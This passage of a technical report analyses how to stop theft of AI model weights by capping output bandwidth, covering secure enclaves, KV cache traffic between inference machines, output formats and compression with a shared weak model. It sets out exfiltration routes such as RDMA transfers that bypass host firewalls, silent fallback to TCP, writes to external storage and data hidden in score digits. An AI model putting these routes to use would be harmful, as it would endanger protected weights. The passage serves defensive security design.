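The *SL5 Standard* (Thiergart et al., version 0.1) uses almost the same test. It places operations that need direct access to the protected weights in Weight Enclaves, and lists training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Everything else stays outside, including lower-risk models. The enclaves have a strict boundary and sit inside a larger isolated network, the SL5 Network, which also covers the staff and systems that work with the weights.

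An enclave may run only authorised software, which the developer must first test and cryptographically sign. The standard prohibits interactive coding there, which rules out the most open-ended form of interpretability research on the most sensitive models. When an AI model writes and runs its own research experiments, the model stays in the enclave and its code runs in confined environments elsewhere in the SL5 Network, as in the agent example.

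The standard allows systems that need a lot of data to be moved next to the model, but it also requires as little software there as possible. An activation classifier or a store for reasoning is a good candidate for moving, because it is small, rarely changes and saves a great deal of traffic. A sandbox is a poor candidate because its purpose is to run new code.

Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. A developer may have several at different sites but may not connect them directly by network, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. At the example cluster's cap, sending a new model to another site would take the same 145 days as stealing one, so the only practical way is to send an encrypted drive by courier. The drive takes a copy of the weights out of the building, and their security depends on the encryption, whoever holds the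 key and the people who carry the drive.

The rule would hinder training much more than inference, since each site can answer requests on its own once it has the model. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres at different locations with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together almost in real time. The SL5 rules would forbid such a link between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible and list this among their open questions. They speculate that sites could instead exchange training updates once a day on physical media.

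The standard also does not specify whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a building, or how low its bandwidth limit should be. The public cannot reach anything in an SL5 Network, so an operator of a public chatbot could copy the inner boundary but would have to design the route to customers separately.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities built only to run trained models and protected at SL5. The design divides each facility into strictly separated partitions connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data through in only one direction. Prompts can enter through a diode that carries nothing out, so the operator can concentrate on the separate path for answers. The rules for passing data between partitions are formally verified, meaning they are mathematically proved to behave as specified.

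The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints make the facilities unsuitable for general use and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also argues that developers can build them now with proven technology, whereas an SL5 enclave needs accelerators with security features that current products only partly provide.

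Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices for an AI data centre that has to withstand a state attacker. The data centre would offer intermittent service that tolerates delays, run fixed software without networking, and keep few people on site. They saw limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre and favoured removing every feature the task doesn't need.

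An analyst who submits a long document and waits for an assessment could use such a facility without much trouble. But the agent in the earlier example needs four tool results before it can answer, so its tool calls alone would take forty minutes if each exchange with the outside took ten. An operator could avoid the wait by putting a few fixed tools and a collection of documents inside, but the agent would then be limited to what the operator had chosen.

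### The zones in NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, Special Publication 800-239, which was open for public comment until 25 September 2026, divides ordinary AI data centres into four zones. The Computing Zone contains the accelerators, the Data Storage Zone holds datasets and models, the Access Zone connects the site to users, and the Management Zone handles administration and monitoring.

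These zones group machines by function, so the same zone can include machines that need the weights and machines that don't. Weights are in the memory of the Computing Zone and on the disks of the Data Storage Zone. But the Computing Zone also prepares training data, which doesn't require weights, and the Data Storage Zone may exchange data and even models with outside parties. Restricting only the Computing Zone would leave the stored copies exposed, while restricting both zones would put a lot of unrelated traffic under the cap. It would be better to separate the storage that holds protected weights from the rest and put it behind the same boundary as the accelerators.

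Servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, change its start-up settings and install firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) even when the main system is off. Guo and Tomlinson connect these controllers to the Management Zone through a separate network. A management machine that can control a weight host this way may be able to gain access to the weights, so it counts as inside the boundary when the test is what a machine *can* read.

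The draft also allows the AI gateway to operate in the Computing Zone for some uses, such as agents. For a narrow output, the gateway needs to run on a separate machine from the weights, but its zone doesn't matter. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate limits on incoming and outgoing gateways as an option for some high-security sites, but they set no figure and don't make the limit depend on model size.

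### Drawing the line around the chip

A weight host contains ordinary processors and an operating system as well as accelerators, but in principle only the accelerators need to read the weights. Confidential computing aims to enforce this separation. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them in protected memory that the rest of the machine can't read. A paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic lists hardware isolation of processors and memory, and attestation (cryptographic proof of what software is running), among the guarantees such a service needs.

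In Weight Enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators that block access from their own host even when an attacker controls it. They note that current products fall short. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area of the host's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to withstand physical attacks. An intruder on the host might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that reveals protected data. To prevent this, the chip could, for example, accept operations only in an approved order or run a few large, fixed programs that developers have checked for leaks.

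For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device built to protect weights, came eighth. With either, an attacker who broke into a host would no longer get the weights directly. The cap would still be useful in case the chip's protection failed.

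Operators would also need a reliable way to state which chips may hold a given model. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties a model's weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of proof from real chips.

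## Fast links between inference machines and the transfer of KV caches

A separate cap for each cluster works only if machines that need a fast connection to each other are behind the same cap. In many services, a large part of the traffic between weight hosts is KV cache, because one machine computes the cache and another uses it. A single 10,000-token prompt can send several gigabytes of cache over the network before the model outputs its first token.

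### Why prefill and decode run on different machines

The accelerators' arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode, which reads the cache again for every new token. If the same accelerators do both jobs, each long prompt delays the answers already in progress. Disaggregated serving uses one pool of machines for prefill and another for decode.

The company DaoCloud describes such a system in *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), a post on the blog of the open-source serving program vLLM. Its team ran GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, on 16 accelerators for prefill and eight for decode. The team started by separating prefill from decode so that the length of other customers' prompts would not affect the pace of an answer. After further tuning, decode took 17 milliseconds per token, within the team's limit of 20.

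The gain from separate pools depends on prompt length. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* gives measurements for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. With 8,000-token prompts, separate pools produced 22 percent more output and cut the time between tokens by 41 percent. With 1,000-token prompts, output did not rise. Moving the cache also takes time. On a server with eight AMD accelerators, *RAPID-Serve* (2026) found average overheads of 1.4 times for throughput and 1.9 times for the wait before the first token.

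Large providers work this way despite that drawback. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, name Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot and the reference deployment of DeepSeek-V3 as examples.

### How a cache moves

Kannan, Schour and colleagues, in *Networking for Distributed Inference in llm-d*, describe the handover in llm-d, an open-source system for serving models on clusters:

1. A routing program assigns the request to a prefill worker and a decode worker, and the prefill worker processes the prompt.
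2. If the two workers have not met before, they exchange descriptions of their memory and check that their software is compatible.
3. The decode worker reads the cache directly out of the prefill worker's accelerator memory, skipping any part it already holds.
4. The prefill worker learns that the transfer is complete and frees the memory.
5. The decode worker writes the answer.

Step 3 uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these transfers bypass the operating system, so a firewall program on the host would not detect them. The card allows access only to memory that its host has registered and issued a key for. This gives no protection once an attacker controls the host, because the host decides what to register.

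Some systems start the transfer before prefill finishes. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Mooncake hides most of the delay by sending the cache layer by layer during prefill.

### How large a cache is

In each of its layers, a model stores a key and a value for every token. Both consist of several parts, called heads, and each head is a short list of numbers. The size of the cache follows from the model's published configuration:

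*bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number*

MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model from 2026, has 62 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and uses 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. Its KV cache therefore takes 2 × 62 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 253,952 bytes, or about 254 kB, per token. The formula needs no adjustment because, as SemiAnalysis notes, every layer uses full attention, so none discards older tokens.

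Suppose the example cluster's model has 80 layers and is otherwise the same. Its KV cache takes up 328 kB per token, the same as Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, so a 10,000-token prompt produces 3.3 GB. If the cluster receives 20 such prompts a second and answers each with 1,000 tokens, it still generates 20,000 tokens a second. The link between the pools then carries about 65 GB a second, roughly 800,000 times the 80 kB of text sent to customers each second. At that rate, the link could carry the full 1 TB of weights in 15 seconds.

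Newer designs have smaller caches. GLM-5.2 compresses the keys and values it stores, and *Serving GLM-5.2 for Agentic Workloads on llm-d* (Ayoub, Fama and colleagues) puts the result at about 45 kB a token. Operators can also compress the cache before sending it, and *AnchorKV* (2026) reports transfers 20 times smaller. The table applies each figure to the same 20 requests a second.

| Model | Cache per token | Traffic between pools | Time to pass 1 TB at that rate |
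|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 328 kB | 65 GB a second | 15 seconds |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 254 kB | 51 GB a second | 20 seconds |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 kB | 9 GB a second | 2 minutes |
| Example model, cache compressed 20-fold | 16 kB | 3.3 GB a second | 5 minutes |

### Why the boundary surrounds the whole group

The operator can't put an output cap between the two pools, because at 80 kB a second a single 3.3 GB cache would take more than 11 hours to arrive. Inspecting the traffic helps only a little. The operator can predict the size of each cache from the formula, so an unusually large transfer would stand out, but a gateway can't check the numbers in a cache any better than those in a customer's adapter. The only sure way to check a cache's contents is to rerun the prefill on a machine that has the weights. The narrow interface can therefore surround the whole group of machines, but not an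 individual machine within it.

Inference hosts would need fast links even without disaggregation, because hosts that share a large model exchange data at every layer. Links inside a rack are faster still. VentureBeat reports a combined 260 TB per second for the chip-to-chip links in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, which has 72 accelerators.

Measured speeds show how wide the gap is between these links and the cap.

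| Link | Measured speed | Source | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-gigabit InfiniBand (a network built for RDMA) | 49.5 GB a second | Kannan and colleagues | 20 seconds |
| RDMA over 100-gigabit Ethernet | 12 GB a second | Kannan and colleagues | 83 seconds |
| Amazon's RDMA network, four interfaces | 9.6 GB a second | NVIDIA | 1.7 minutes |
| TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, at its best | 4.9 GB a second | Kannan and colleagues | 3.4 minutes |
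| TCP as an unplanned fallback | about 0.1 GB a second | NVIDIA | 2.8 hours |

In the last case, customers waited about 98 seconds for the first token, which made the service useless. The link was still more than 1,000 times faster than the example cluster's output budget.

Operators also use such links to move model weights. Licker and colleagues at the AI search company Perplexity can send a trillion-parameter model's updated weights directly from the training machines to the inference machines in 1.3 seconds.

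A group of accelerators large enough for disaggregated serving can still have a low output rate. Ayoub and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 on 64 accelerators in eight hosts, with three prefill groups and one decode group. At the highest load they tested, the system took in 431,000 tokens a second and generated 6,281, or 25 kB a second at 4 bytes a token. GLM-5.2's weights take up about 744 GB at one byte per parameter, so sending them out at that rate would take 343 days.

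The margin shrinks if the fast network connects more accelerators. Yoon and Yu propose a network that could connect 3,072, as many as in 38 of the example clusters. If all of them formed one group with one exit, the output budget would be about 3 MB a second, enough to send out 1 TB in less than four days. A large network can still serve several smaller groups if no traffic can pass between them.

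### Cache stores on other servers and disks

Keeping KV caches after an answer saves a great deal of computation, because the model then has to process only the new part of the next request's input. Ayoub and colleagues examined 219 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request from the main agent had 195,000 input tokens and produced 317 output tokens, and 96 percent of turns repeated at least nine tenths of their input from an earlier turn.

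Accelerator memory fills quickly, so operators move idle caches to the host's main memory, then its disks, and sometimes other servers. Main memory and local disks are already inside the boundary because they belong to a weight host. A separate cache server also belongs inside, even though it does not need the weights, because its traffic is far larger than the token output. For the example model, the cache of one 195,000-token request is 64 GB, while the text of the answer is about 1.3 kB.

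Transferring only part of the cache reduces the traffic, but by far too little. *SAC* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that looks up only selected earlier tokens, uses 21 percent of the cache with a context of 128,000 tokens. *SmartGen* (2026) sends only the entries that decode is likely to need. A fifth of the example's 3.3 GB cache would still take up the cluster's whole output budget for more than two hours.

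A single setting can determine whether a cache store is inside the boundary. The transfer library NIXL, which llm-d uses, can write to a local disk, a file server or a cloud provider's object storage through the same interface. If it writes to object storage that other systems can also reach, a compromised host could send large amounts of data out that way. Encrypting the cache protects customers' conversations there, but it doesn't protect the model weights, because the host could encrypt those and write them to the same storage. The operator should remove the parts of the library that connect to outside storage and also block those connections on the network.

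*A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) favours pools of memory that many machines can read directly, since one machine can then write a cache once for all the others to use. This is efficient, but a pool shared by several clusters also connects them. Someone who breaks into one cluster gains a fast path towards the rest, which weakens the separation that a cap for each cluster depends on. A safer design gives each cluster its own store and routes a returning customer to the cluster that already has the conversation's cache.

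### Caches sent between data centres

Until recently, KV caches were so large that prefill and decode had to run in the same building. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, shows how that is changing. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, a server with eight accelerators running MiniMax-M2.5 produces cache at about 60 gigabits a second. MiMo-V2-Flash, in which most layers cache only recent tokens, produces under 5 gigabits a second.

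The study's main case is an internal model with a trillion parameters and a similarly small cache. One cluster of 32 fast accelerators does prefill for prompts longer than about 19,000 tokens and sends the caches over a 100-gigabit link to a second cluster of 64 slower accelerators. The link carries 13 gigabits a second on average. Throughput is 54 percent higher than with 96 of the slower accelerators alone, which would cost less. At equal cost, the gain is about 15 percent. The researchers calculated these figures from measured speeds and did not observe them in a live service.

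Engineers would consider 13 gigabits per second a modest load, but it equals 1.6 GB per second, about 20,000 times the example cluster's output budget and enough to carry 1 TB in about ten minutes. Both sites and the link between them would therefore have to lie inside one security boundary. The rules that Thiergart and colleagues set for Weight Enclaves exclude this, because enclaves at different sites may not connect by network. An operator with less demanding requirements could encrypt the link and treat the two sites as one group, but would then have to defend both buildings and the cable between them.

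Smaller caches reduce the traffic inside a group, but they also make it practical to spread the group across cities.

### Loading the weights at start-up

Loading weights onto a host at start-up doesn't count as egress, but the link used can usually send data out just as fast. A 100-gigabit connection to a file server could send out the example model in the same 80 seconds it took to load.

The link is harmless if the file server is inside the boundary. Otherwise, the operator needs either a connection that carries data only inwards, such as a data diode, or a server that can't accept data from the hosts. The same applies to machines that supply weights from their own memory. NVIDIA lists fast start-up and frequent updates from a training run among the uses of NIXL. A training cluster that sends new weights directly to inference hosts belongs in the same group as those hosts.

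### Closing the fast network

According to Yoon and Yu, accelerator servers commonly have three kinds of connection. Chip-to-chip links join the accelerators within a server, a 400-gigabit RDMA card for each accelerator connects it to other servers, and ordinary network cards carry requests, storage traffic and management traffic. Requests and answers need only the ordinary cards, so the output cap applies there, and the RDMA network should connect only the servers to each other.

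Yoon and Yu's own design comes close to this by moving caches over a separate optical network, while requests and generated tokens stay on the ordinary one. They chose it because they calculate that it costs 55 to 78 percent as much as a conventional network with some shared capacity. An optical switch also suits a defender because it only connects one fibre to another and does not forward data by address. The program that sets those connections controls which machines can communicate, so it has to be inside the boundary too. The performance results come from simulations of up to 256 accelerators.

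Shared equipment makes this separation harder to maintain. RDMA can run over ordinary Ethernet, and Guo and Tomlinson mention easy integration with existing infrastructure as one reason to choose a network. On machines that hold model weights, this integration creates network routes that someone then has to close. The NIST draft also describes data transfer nodes, which move large volumes of data between outside and inside storage at high speed. None of these nodes should connect to the cache network.

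Automatic recovery is another risk, because when RDMA fails, the transfer software may silently switch to TCP on the ordinary network, which leads outside. llm-d forced such a switch during a load test, and 436 of 5,400 requests timed out. It is better for a host to refuse to start than to fall back, and Kannan and colleagues provide checks that run before the serving program starts. New workers in llm-d also pair up without a central list of members. The handshake checks whether their software is compatible, but the operator also needs a fixed list to know whether a machine is authorised.

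Encryption protects the links against anyone who taps a cable or connects an extra device. The *SL5 Standard*, in its control on *Cryptographic Protection*, requires accelerators in Weight Enclaves to encrypt everything they send each other. For traffic between facilities in the wider SL5 Network, it calls for at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack already encrypts the links among its 72 accelerators and 36 processors. By contrast, Lambda (2025) states that storage traffic on its cloud clusters is not encrypted by default.

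Link encryption does not stop an attacker who controls a host that can read the data before encryption or after decryption. The *SL5 Standard* calls for accelerators that can block their own host. These accelerators therefore have to block the host's access to the relevant memory before they decrypt incoming data, and finish encrypting before they restore access. Hosts would then pass on caches they could not read.

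### What operators lose by keeping caches inside

If the boundary surrounds a complete group of inference machines with its own cache store, disaggregated serving works as before. Losses come from drawing the boundary around only part of a group or from giving up connections to other groups.

If the boundary enclosed only a single host, the operator would lose the gains from running prefill and decode in separate pools, although *RAPID-Serve* offers a partial substitute by running the two phases separately on the same accelerator. The larger problem is that each host would have less memory for the cache. Ayoub and colleagues measured room for about 1.8 million tokens of cache on one host that held all of GLM-5.2, and about 5.2 million on each of two hosts that shared the weights.

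Having no cache store at all would be worse. Ayoub and colleagues limited the accelerators' own cache and tested what happened when a conversation no longer fitted. Restoring its cache from main memory took about 59 milliseconds. Without that store, the model had to process about 45,000 tokens again, the first token took 59 seconds to arrive instead of 8.3, and throughput fell by 78 percent. The test used the weight hosts' own main memory, so an operator can get this benefit without any cache leaving those hosts.

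Giving up transfers between sites reduces throughput by about 15 percent at equal spending, if the estimate by Moonshot AI and Tsinghua holds for other models. The loss from giving up caches shared between clusters is greatest when a conversation continues on a cluster that has not handled it before, because that cluster has to process the whole history again. Sending each conversation back to the same cluster avoids most of this reprocessing. A router outside the boundary can do so using only a conversation number, as long as the cluster has not failed or filled up.

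## How many bits each kind of response needs

With a group of machines behind one boundary, the operator must still decide how much each response may carry out. The width of the output channel is the number of bits in a response, and its rate is the number of bits that leave each second. The cap limits the rate, but the features available to customers determine the width. If the example cluster answers 40 requests a second with 500 tokens each, a feature that doubles the size of every response also doubles the output budget. If the operator raises the cap to match, a thief needs half as long to take out the same amount of data.

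### Plain text

Plain text takes about 32 bits a token, because a token averages about four characters and computers normally store each character in 8 bits. If the tokenizer runs outside the boundary, the host sends only token numbers, and for a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, log₂(200,000) = 17.6 bits a token are always enough. This cuts the example cluster's output from 80 kB to 44 kB a second, and customers receive the same text.

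Operators can also limit the length of responses. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an API that lets customers set a maximum number of tokens and choose low, medium or high verbosity. If the operator enforces its own maximum of 2,000 visible tokens, no text answer can exceed about 35,000 bits. Sorting an email into one of eight categories takes only 3 bits, provided that a machine outside the boundary turns the category number into its name.

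### Token probabilities

Customers may also want to know how confident the model was. OpenAI can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, each with the logarithm of its probability. If each logarithm is stored as a 32-bit number next to a 17.6-bit token number, the 20 pairs take about 990 bits, 31 times as many as the characters of the output token. If every customer turned this on, the example cluster would send out 2.5 MB a second, and a thief using the whole channel could take the 1 TB of weights in less than five days instead of 145.

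Returning scores for the entire vocabulary would take 800 kB per token. The cluster would then need to send 16 GB a second, enough to carry the weights out in about a minute. RAND's example of a safe function, which returns the generated tokens or the logits, therefore keeps the channel narrow only if there is also a limit on the number and precision of the logits it returns.

An attacker on the host could also change the last digits of a score without anyone noticing, because neither the customer nor a gateway knows what they should be. Rounding removes those digits. With five alternatives and 8-bit scores, the response shrinks from 990 to 128 bits a token. Many customers need less than that. For example, someone who uses the model to detect spam wants one probability per email.

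After researchers showed in 2024 that ordinary customers could use such scores to extract part of a model, several providers restricted access to the scores. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, but smaller models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna, can. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets customers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. The service ignores requests for probabilities and always returns that field empty.

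Google, by contrast, announced the scores for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), which presents them as a way to build more reliable applications. A developer later complained in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a post on Google's developer forum, that a newer interface lacked them. A defender who switches the scores off for the most capable models would therefore disappoint some customers but would not be unusual in the industry.

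### Embeddings and multiple answers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and search systems use embeddings to find similar texts. An embedding of 3,000 32-bit numbers takes 12 kB, as much as 3,000 tokens of text, even if the input was a single sentence. A customer who indexes a million documents would receive 12 GB, or 1.7 days of the example cluster's entire output budget.

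Rounding an embedding's numbers from 32 bits to 8 cuts its size to a quarter. But embeddings usually come from small, dedicated models whose theft would matter much less, so the operator can run the embedding service outside the weight boundary. If the embeddings came from the protected model, the operator would do better to switch them off, because a gateway can't check what a list of numbers means.

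Asking for several answers in one request makes the response larger but doesn't raise the cluster's total output rate. OpenAI's interface allows up to 128 answers per request, while Anthropic's compatibility service allows exactly one. At 500 tokens each, 128 answers take up 256 kB. The cluster still generates only 20,000 tokens a second, so it serves fewer requests.

Often the customer needs only the best of these answers. Redwood Research suggested choosing it inside the boundary, sending it out, and storing the others for later inspection. This reduces egress well below the output of 20,000 tokens a second. It does not work if the customer's own program has to judge the answers, because then all of them have to leave.

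### Images, sound, video and files

Brown and colleagues estimated how long a theft would take and found that the kind of output a model produces can strongly affect the risk. A 1 MB picture is as large as 250,000 tokens of text. If one in a hundred of the example cluster's answers included such a picture, the pictures alone would need 400 kB a second, five times the text budget.

Many models that generate media first produce a sequence of compact codes, which a separate program, the decoder, turns into pixels or sound. The operator can run the decoder on a machine that has no access to the protected weights. Only the codes then cross the boundary, and the gateway can check that each code is in the allowed range. With 4,000 codes of 14 bits each, the picture needs 7 kB instead of 1 MB. If one answer in a hundred included a picture, the pictures would add only 2.8 kB a second.

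Sizes vary a great deal between models, so the figures in this table are illustrations.

| Response | Usual form | Narrower form | Size of narrower form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 500 tokens | 2 kB of characters | Token numbers | 1.1 kB |
| The same text with 20 probabilities a token | 62 kB | Five probabilities, 8-bit scores | 8 kB |
| 128 answers of 500 tokens | 256 kB | The best one, chosen inside | 1.1 kB |
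| Embedding of 3,000 numbers | 12 kB | 8-bit numbers | 3 kB |
| Image | 1 MB | 4,000 codes | 7 kB |
| One minute of speech | 2.9 MB | 6,000 codes | 8 kB |
| Ten seconds of video | 6 MB | 100,000 codes | 200 kB |

Some media models represent an image as a grid of continuous numbers instead of such codes. A grid of perhaps 250,000 numbers at two bytes each takes 0.5 MB, which saves little and gives the gateway nothing to check. For these models, the operator can have the protected model write a detailed description and a less sensitive image model outside draw the picture from it. The description might take only 400 bytes, but the outside model's ability limits the quality of the picture.

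Similarly, OpenAI's interface offers speech in six formats, some of them uncompressed or losslessly compressed. These preserve every sample, including detail that no listener can hear, which leaves room for hidden data. If a decoder outside the boundary produces the sound, the customer can choose any format without affecting egress. Sending only the words takes even less data, about 800 bytes a minute, and ordinary speech software can read them aloud, but the protected model then has no control over tone.

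Even when sent as codes, a ten-second video would use the example cluster's whole output budget for 2.5 seconds. An operator would do better to serve video from a separate cluster with its own cap than to raise the cap on a text model.

The model can produce a large file without outputting all of its data. If a customer wants a 5 MB spreadsheet, the model can write a 4 kB program, and a sandbox outside the boundary can run it to create the file. OpenAI also lists optional additions to a response, including the output of programs that the model ran and screenshots from a computer it controlled. These data come from tools, which belong outside the boundary.

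When OpenAI streams an answer, it pads each message with random characters by default so that an eavesdropper can't infer the text from the message sizes. A machine outside the boundary has to add this padding, because a gateway couldn't distinguish random characters sent by a weight host from encrypted weights.

### Withholding the reasoning

For many current models, the largest saving comes from hidden reasoning, which made up 3,000 of the 4,100 tokens generated in the agent task. Providers already hide the raw text from customers. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, and on some models it omits even that by default.

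Reasoning hidden from customers can still leave the boundary in encrypted form. Each block of Claude's reasoning comes with a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full text. The customer's software stores the signature and returns it with the next request so the model can continue where it stopped. OpenAI also offers an encrypted copy, for customers who don't want the company to store their conversations.

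Encrypted data looks random, so it can't be compressed. If the weight host instead compressed the reasoning before sending it out, and a machine outside encrypted it for the customer, the agent task's 3,000 reasoning tokens might take only about 500 bytes instead of 12 kB. Storing the reasoning inside the boundary would require sending out even fewer bytes, but the store would have to keep it for at least as long as the conversation lasts, and some customers forbid storage.

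A summary is a compromise for customers who want to follow the model's reasoning. The summarising program has to run behind the narrow interface because it reads all of the reasoning. If it reduces 3,000 tokens to 200, the summary takes 800 bytes as plain text. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the response also includes a field that shows how many of the billed tokens were reasoning.

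Some customers want more than a summary of the model's reasoning. McCanna looked through Claude Code's session logs, found a 600-character signature where the reasoning should have been, and warned readers to know this before promising anyone an audit trail. An operator could store the full text internally and release it for individual sessions when an auditor asks. This serves occasional investigations, but not customers who want to monitor every step their agents take.

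### How a shared weak model compresses text

The visible text can shrink much further if both sides of the boundary have a copy of the same weak model. This can be an open model, or an older one whose theft wouldn't matter. For each position, it estimates how likely every possible next token is. The host then encodes the token that the strong model actually chose, using few bits if the weak model expected it and many if it did not:

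*bits for a token = −log₂(probability the weak model gave that token)*

A token with a probability of 99 percent takes about 0.015 bits to encode, one with 50 percent takes 1 bit, and one with 1 percent takes 6.6 bits. A phrase of four tokens with probabilities of 90, 99, 50 and 1 percent therefore takes 7.8 bits, compared with 70 bits as token numbers and 128 bits as characters.

Arithmetic coding, the standard method for this, avoids rounding each token up to a whole bit:

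1. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability.
2. The sender keeps the share that belongs to the actual token and divides it again for the next one.
3. After the last token, the sender transmits a number that lies in the remaining interval. Likely text leaves a wide interval, and a short number is enough to locate it.
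4. The receiver runs the same weak model, makes the same divisions and reads off the tokens one by one.

The average number of bits a response needs depends on how varied the strong model's answers are and how far the weak model's predictions differ from the strong model's. In a 2024 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposed reducing both by training the weak model to imitate the strong one and rewarding the strong one for short answers that the weak one can predict well. The outside machine numbers each request, and the host returns only that number and the compressed answer.

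### How far text has been compressed

For the same post, Fabien Roger tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open models. Roger trained a larger model on a set of instructions and answers called Alpaca, trained a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers, then measured how well the smaller model predicted new ones. The new answers needed less than 1 bit per token. Results improved as both models grew, but Greenblatt thought that 0.1 bits, the figure used for the optimistic estimates, was unlikely without further measures. The larger model always chose its most likely next token, which makes its text easier to predict than text produced by the random sampling many services use.

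In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger, Carlini and Warr sorted a large public collection of real conversations with language models into 50 topics and trained a small adapter for each of ten topics. The weak model was Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. They compared the compressed size with about 15 bits per token, the number of bits needed to write a token number in Mistral's vocabulary.

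Without an adapter, Mistral compressed the text to 18 percent of that size, or 2.7 bits a token. The right adapter halved this to 9 percent. A program that chose the adapter from the prompt alone picked the right one only 55 percent of the time, but the text still compressed to 10 percent, or 1.4 bits a token, because even a wrong adapter helps. The host could also try all ten adapters and name the best one, which would take less than 4 bits per response. Ordinary compression programs such as gzip reached only 36 to 49 percent on similar chats.

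The table applies these figures to the example cluster, assuming that the cap equals its output budget and that a thief uses the whole channel.

| Form of the text | Bits a token | Output of the cluster | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters with 20 probabilities | about 1,020 | 2.6 MB a second | 4.5 days |
| Characters | 32 | 80 kB a second | 145 days |
| Token numbers | 17.6 | 44 kB a second | 263 days |
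| Compressed with Mistral | 2.7 | 6.8 kB a second | 4.7 years |
| Compressed with Mistral and adapters | 1.4 | 3.5 kB a second | 9 years |
| Compressed to 1 bit | 1 | 2.5 kB a second | 12.7 years |

Compression also makes the defence depend less on guesswork. The four-year estimate for the uncompressed channel assumed that a thief could use only a tenth of it without attracting attention. At 1.4 bits a token, the theft takes nine years even if the thief uses every bit. The remaining bits are harder to inspect, however, because well-compressed text looks as random as encrypted data until someone decompresses it.

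A cap this low has to suit the text that customers request. In the experiment, role-play conversations needed about 0.8 bits per token and creative writing needed 1.7. Some text barely compresses. A thousand random digits, for example, need about 3,300 bits whichever model predicts them. If requests like this become common, the operator has to raise the cap or make customers wait.

Compression does little to protect a small secret. Rinberg estimated in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that a team of about 20 AI safety researchers receives 5 GB of model output a week. If such a team had a private adapter of 100 MB and its servers sent out 1 GB a day, a thief who controlled all of that output could steal the adapter in 2.4 hours. Compressing the output with topic adapters would extend this to one day.

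### When the two copies disagree

Decompression fails if the copies of the weak model compute even slightly different probabilities. The receiver then reads a wrong token, predicts the following one from the wrong text, and loses the rest of the answer. Such differences arise easily because rounding varies with the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together. Many earlier studies missed the problem because compression and decompression ran on the same machine.

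Rinberg and co-authors write that operators can address this by using identical hardware and software on both sides, adding a few helper bits that bring the two copies back into agreement, or restarting the encoding at regular intervals so that an error corrupts only one block. They still consider reliable compression between different machines an open problem.

Resending failed answers as plain text quickly reduces the savings. The average rises from 1.4 to 1.7 bits a token if one answer in a hundred is resent at 32 bits a token, and more than doubles if one in twenty is.

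Computing power is less of an obstacle. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) compressed up to 181 kB of text a second to about a seventh of its size on a single NVIDIA A100, an accelerator from 2020. That speed is more than twice the example cluster's text output. Decompression probably needs more chips, because the receiver has to recover each token before it can predict the next one.

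### Shorter answers and yes-or-no questions

Chatbot customers rarely need one exact wording, so Rinberg and co-authors asked Claude Opus 4.5, the largest of the three models they used, to solve competition mathematics problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter as long. Without stock phrases, each character was harder to predict, but the rewrites still compressed to 3.9 percent of the original solutions' size, compared with 7.3 percent without rewriting. Rewriting and compression together shrank a typical answer from about 18,000 bits to 700. Choosing the most compressible of several answers hardly changed how many were correct, but the researchers did not measure whether explanations remained clear.

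Researchers have also tried an extreme form of compression based on the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, a smaller Claude model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises the solution. Only the ten answers, one bit each, cross the boundary, because a copy of Haiku inside it can work out the same questions from the prompt.

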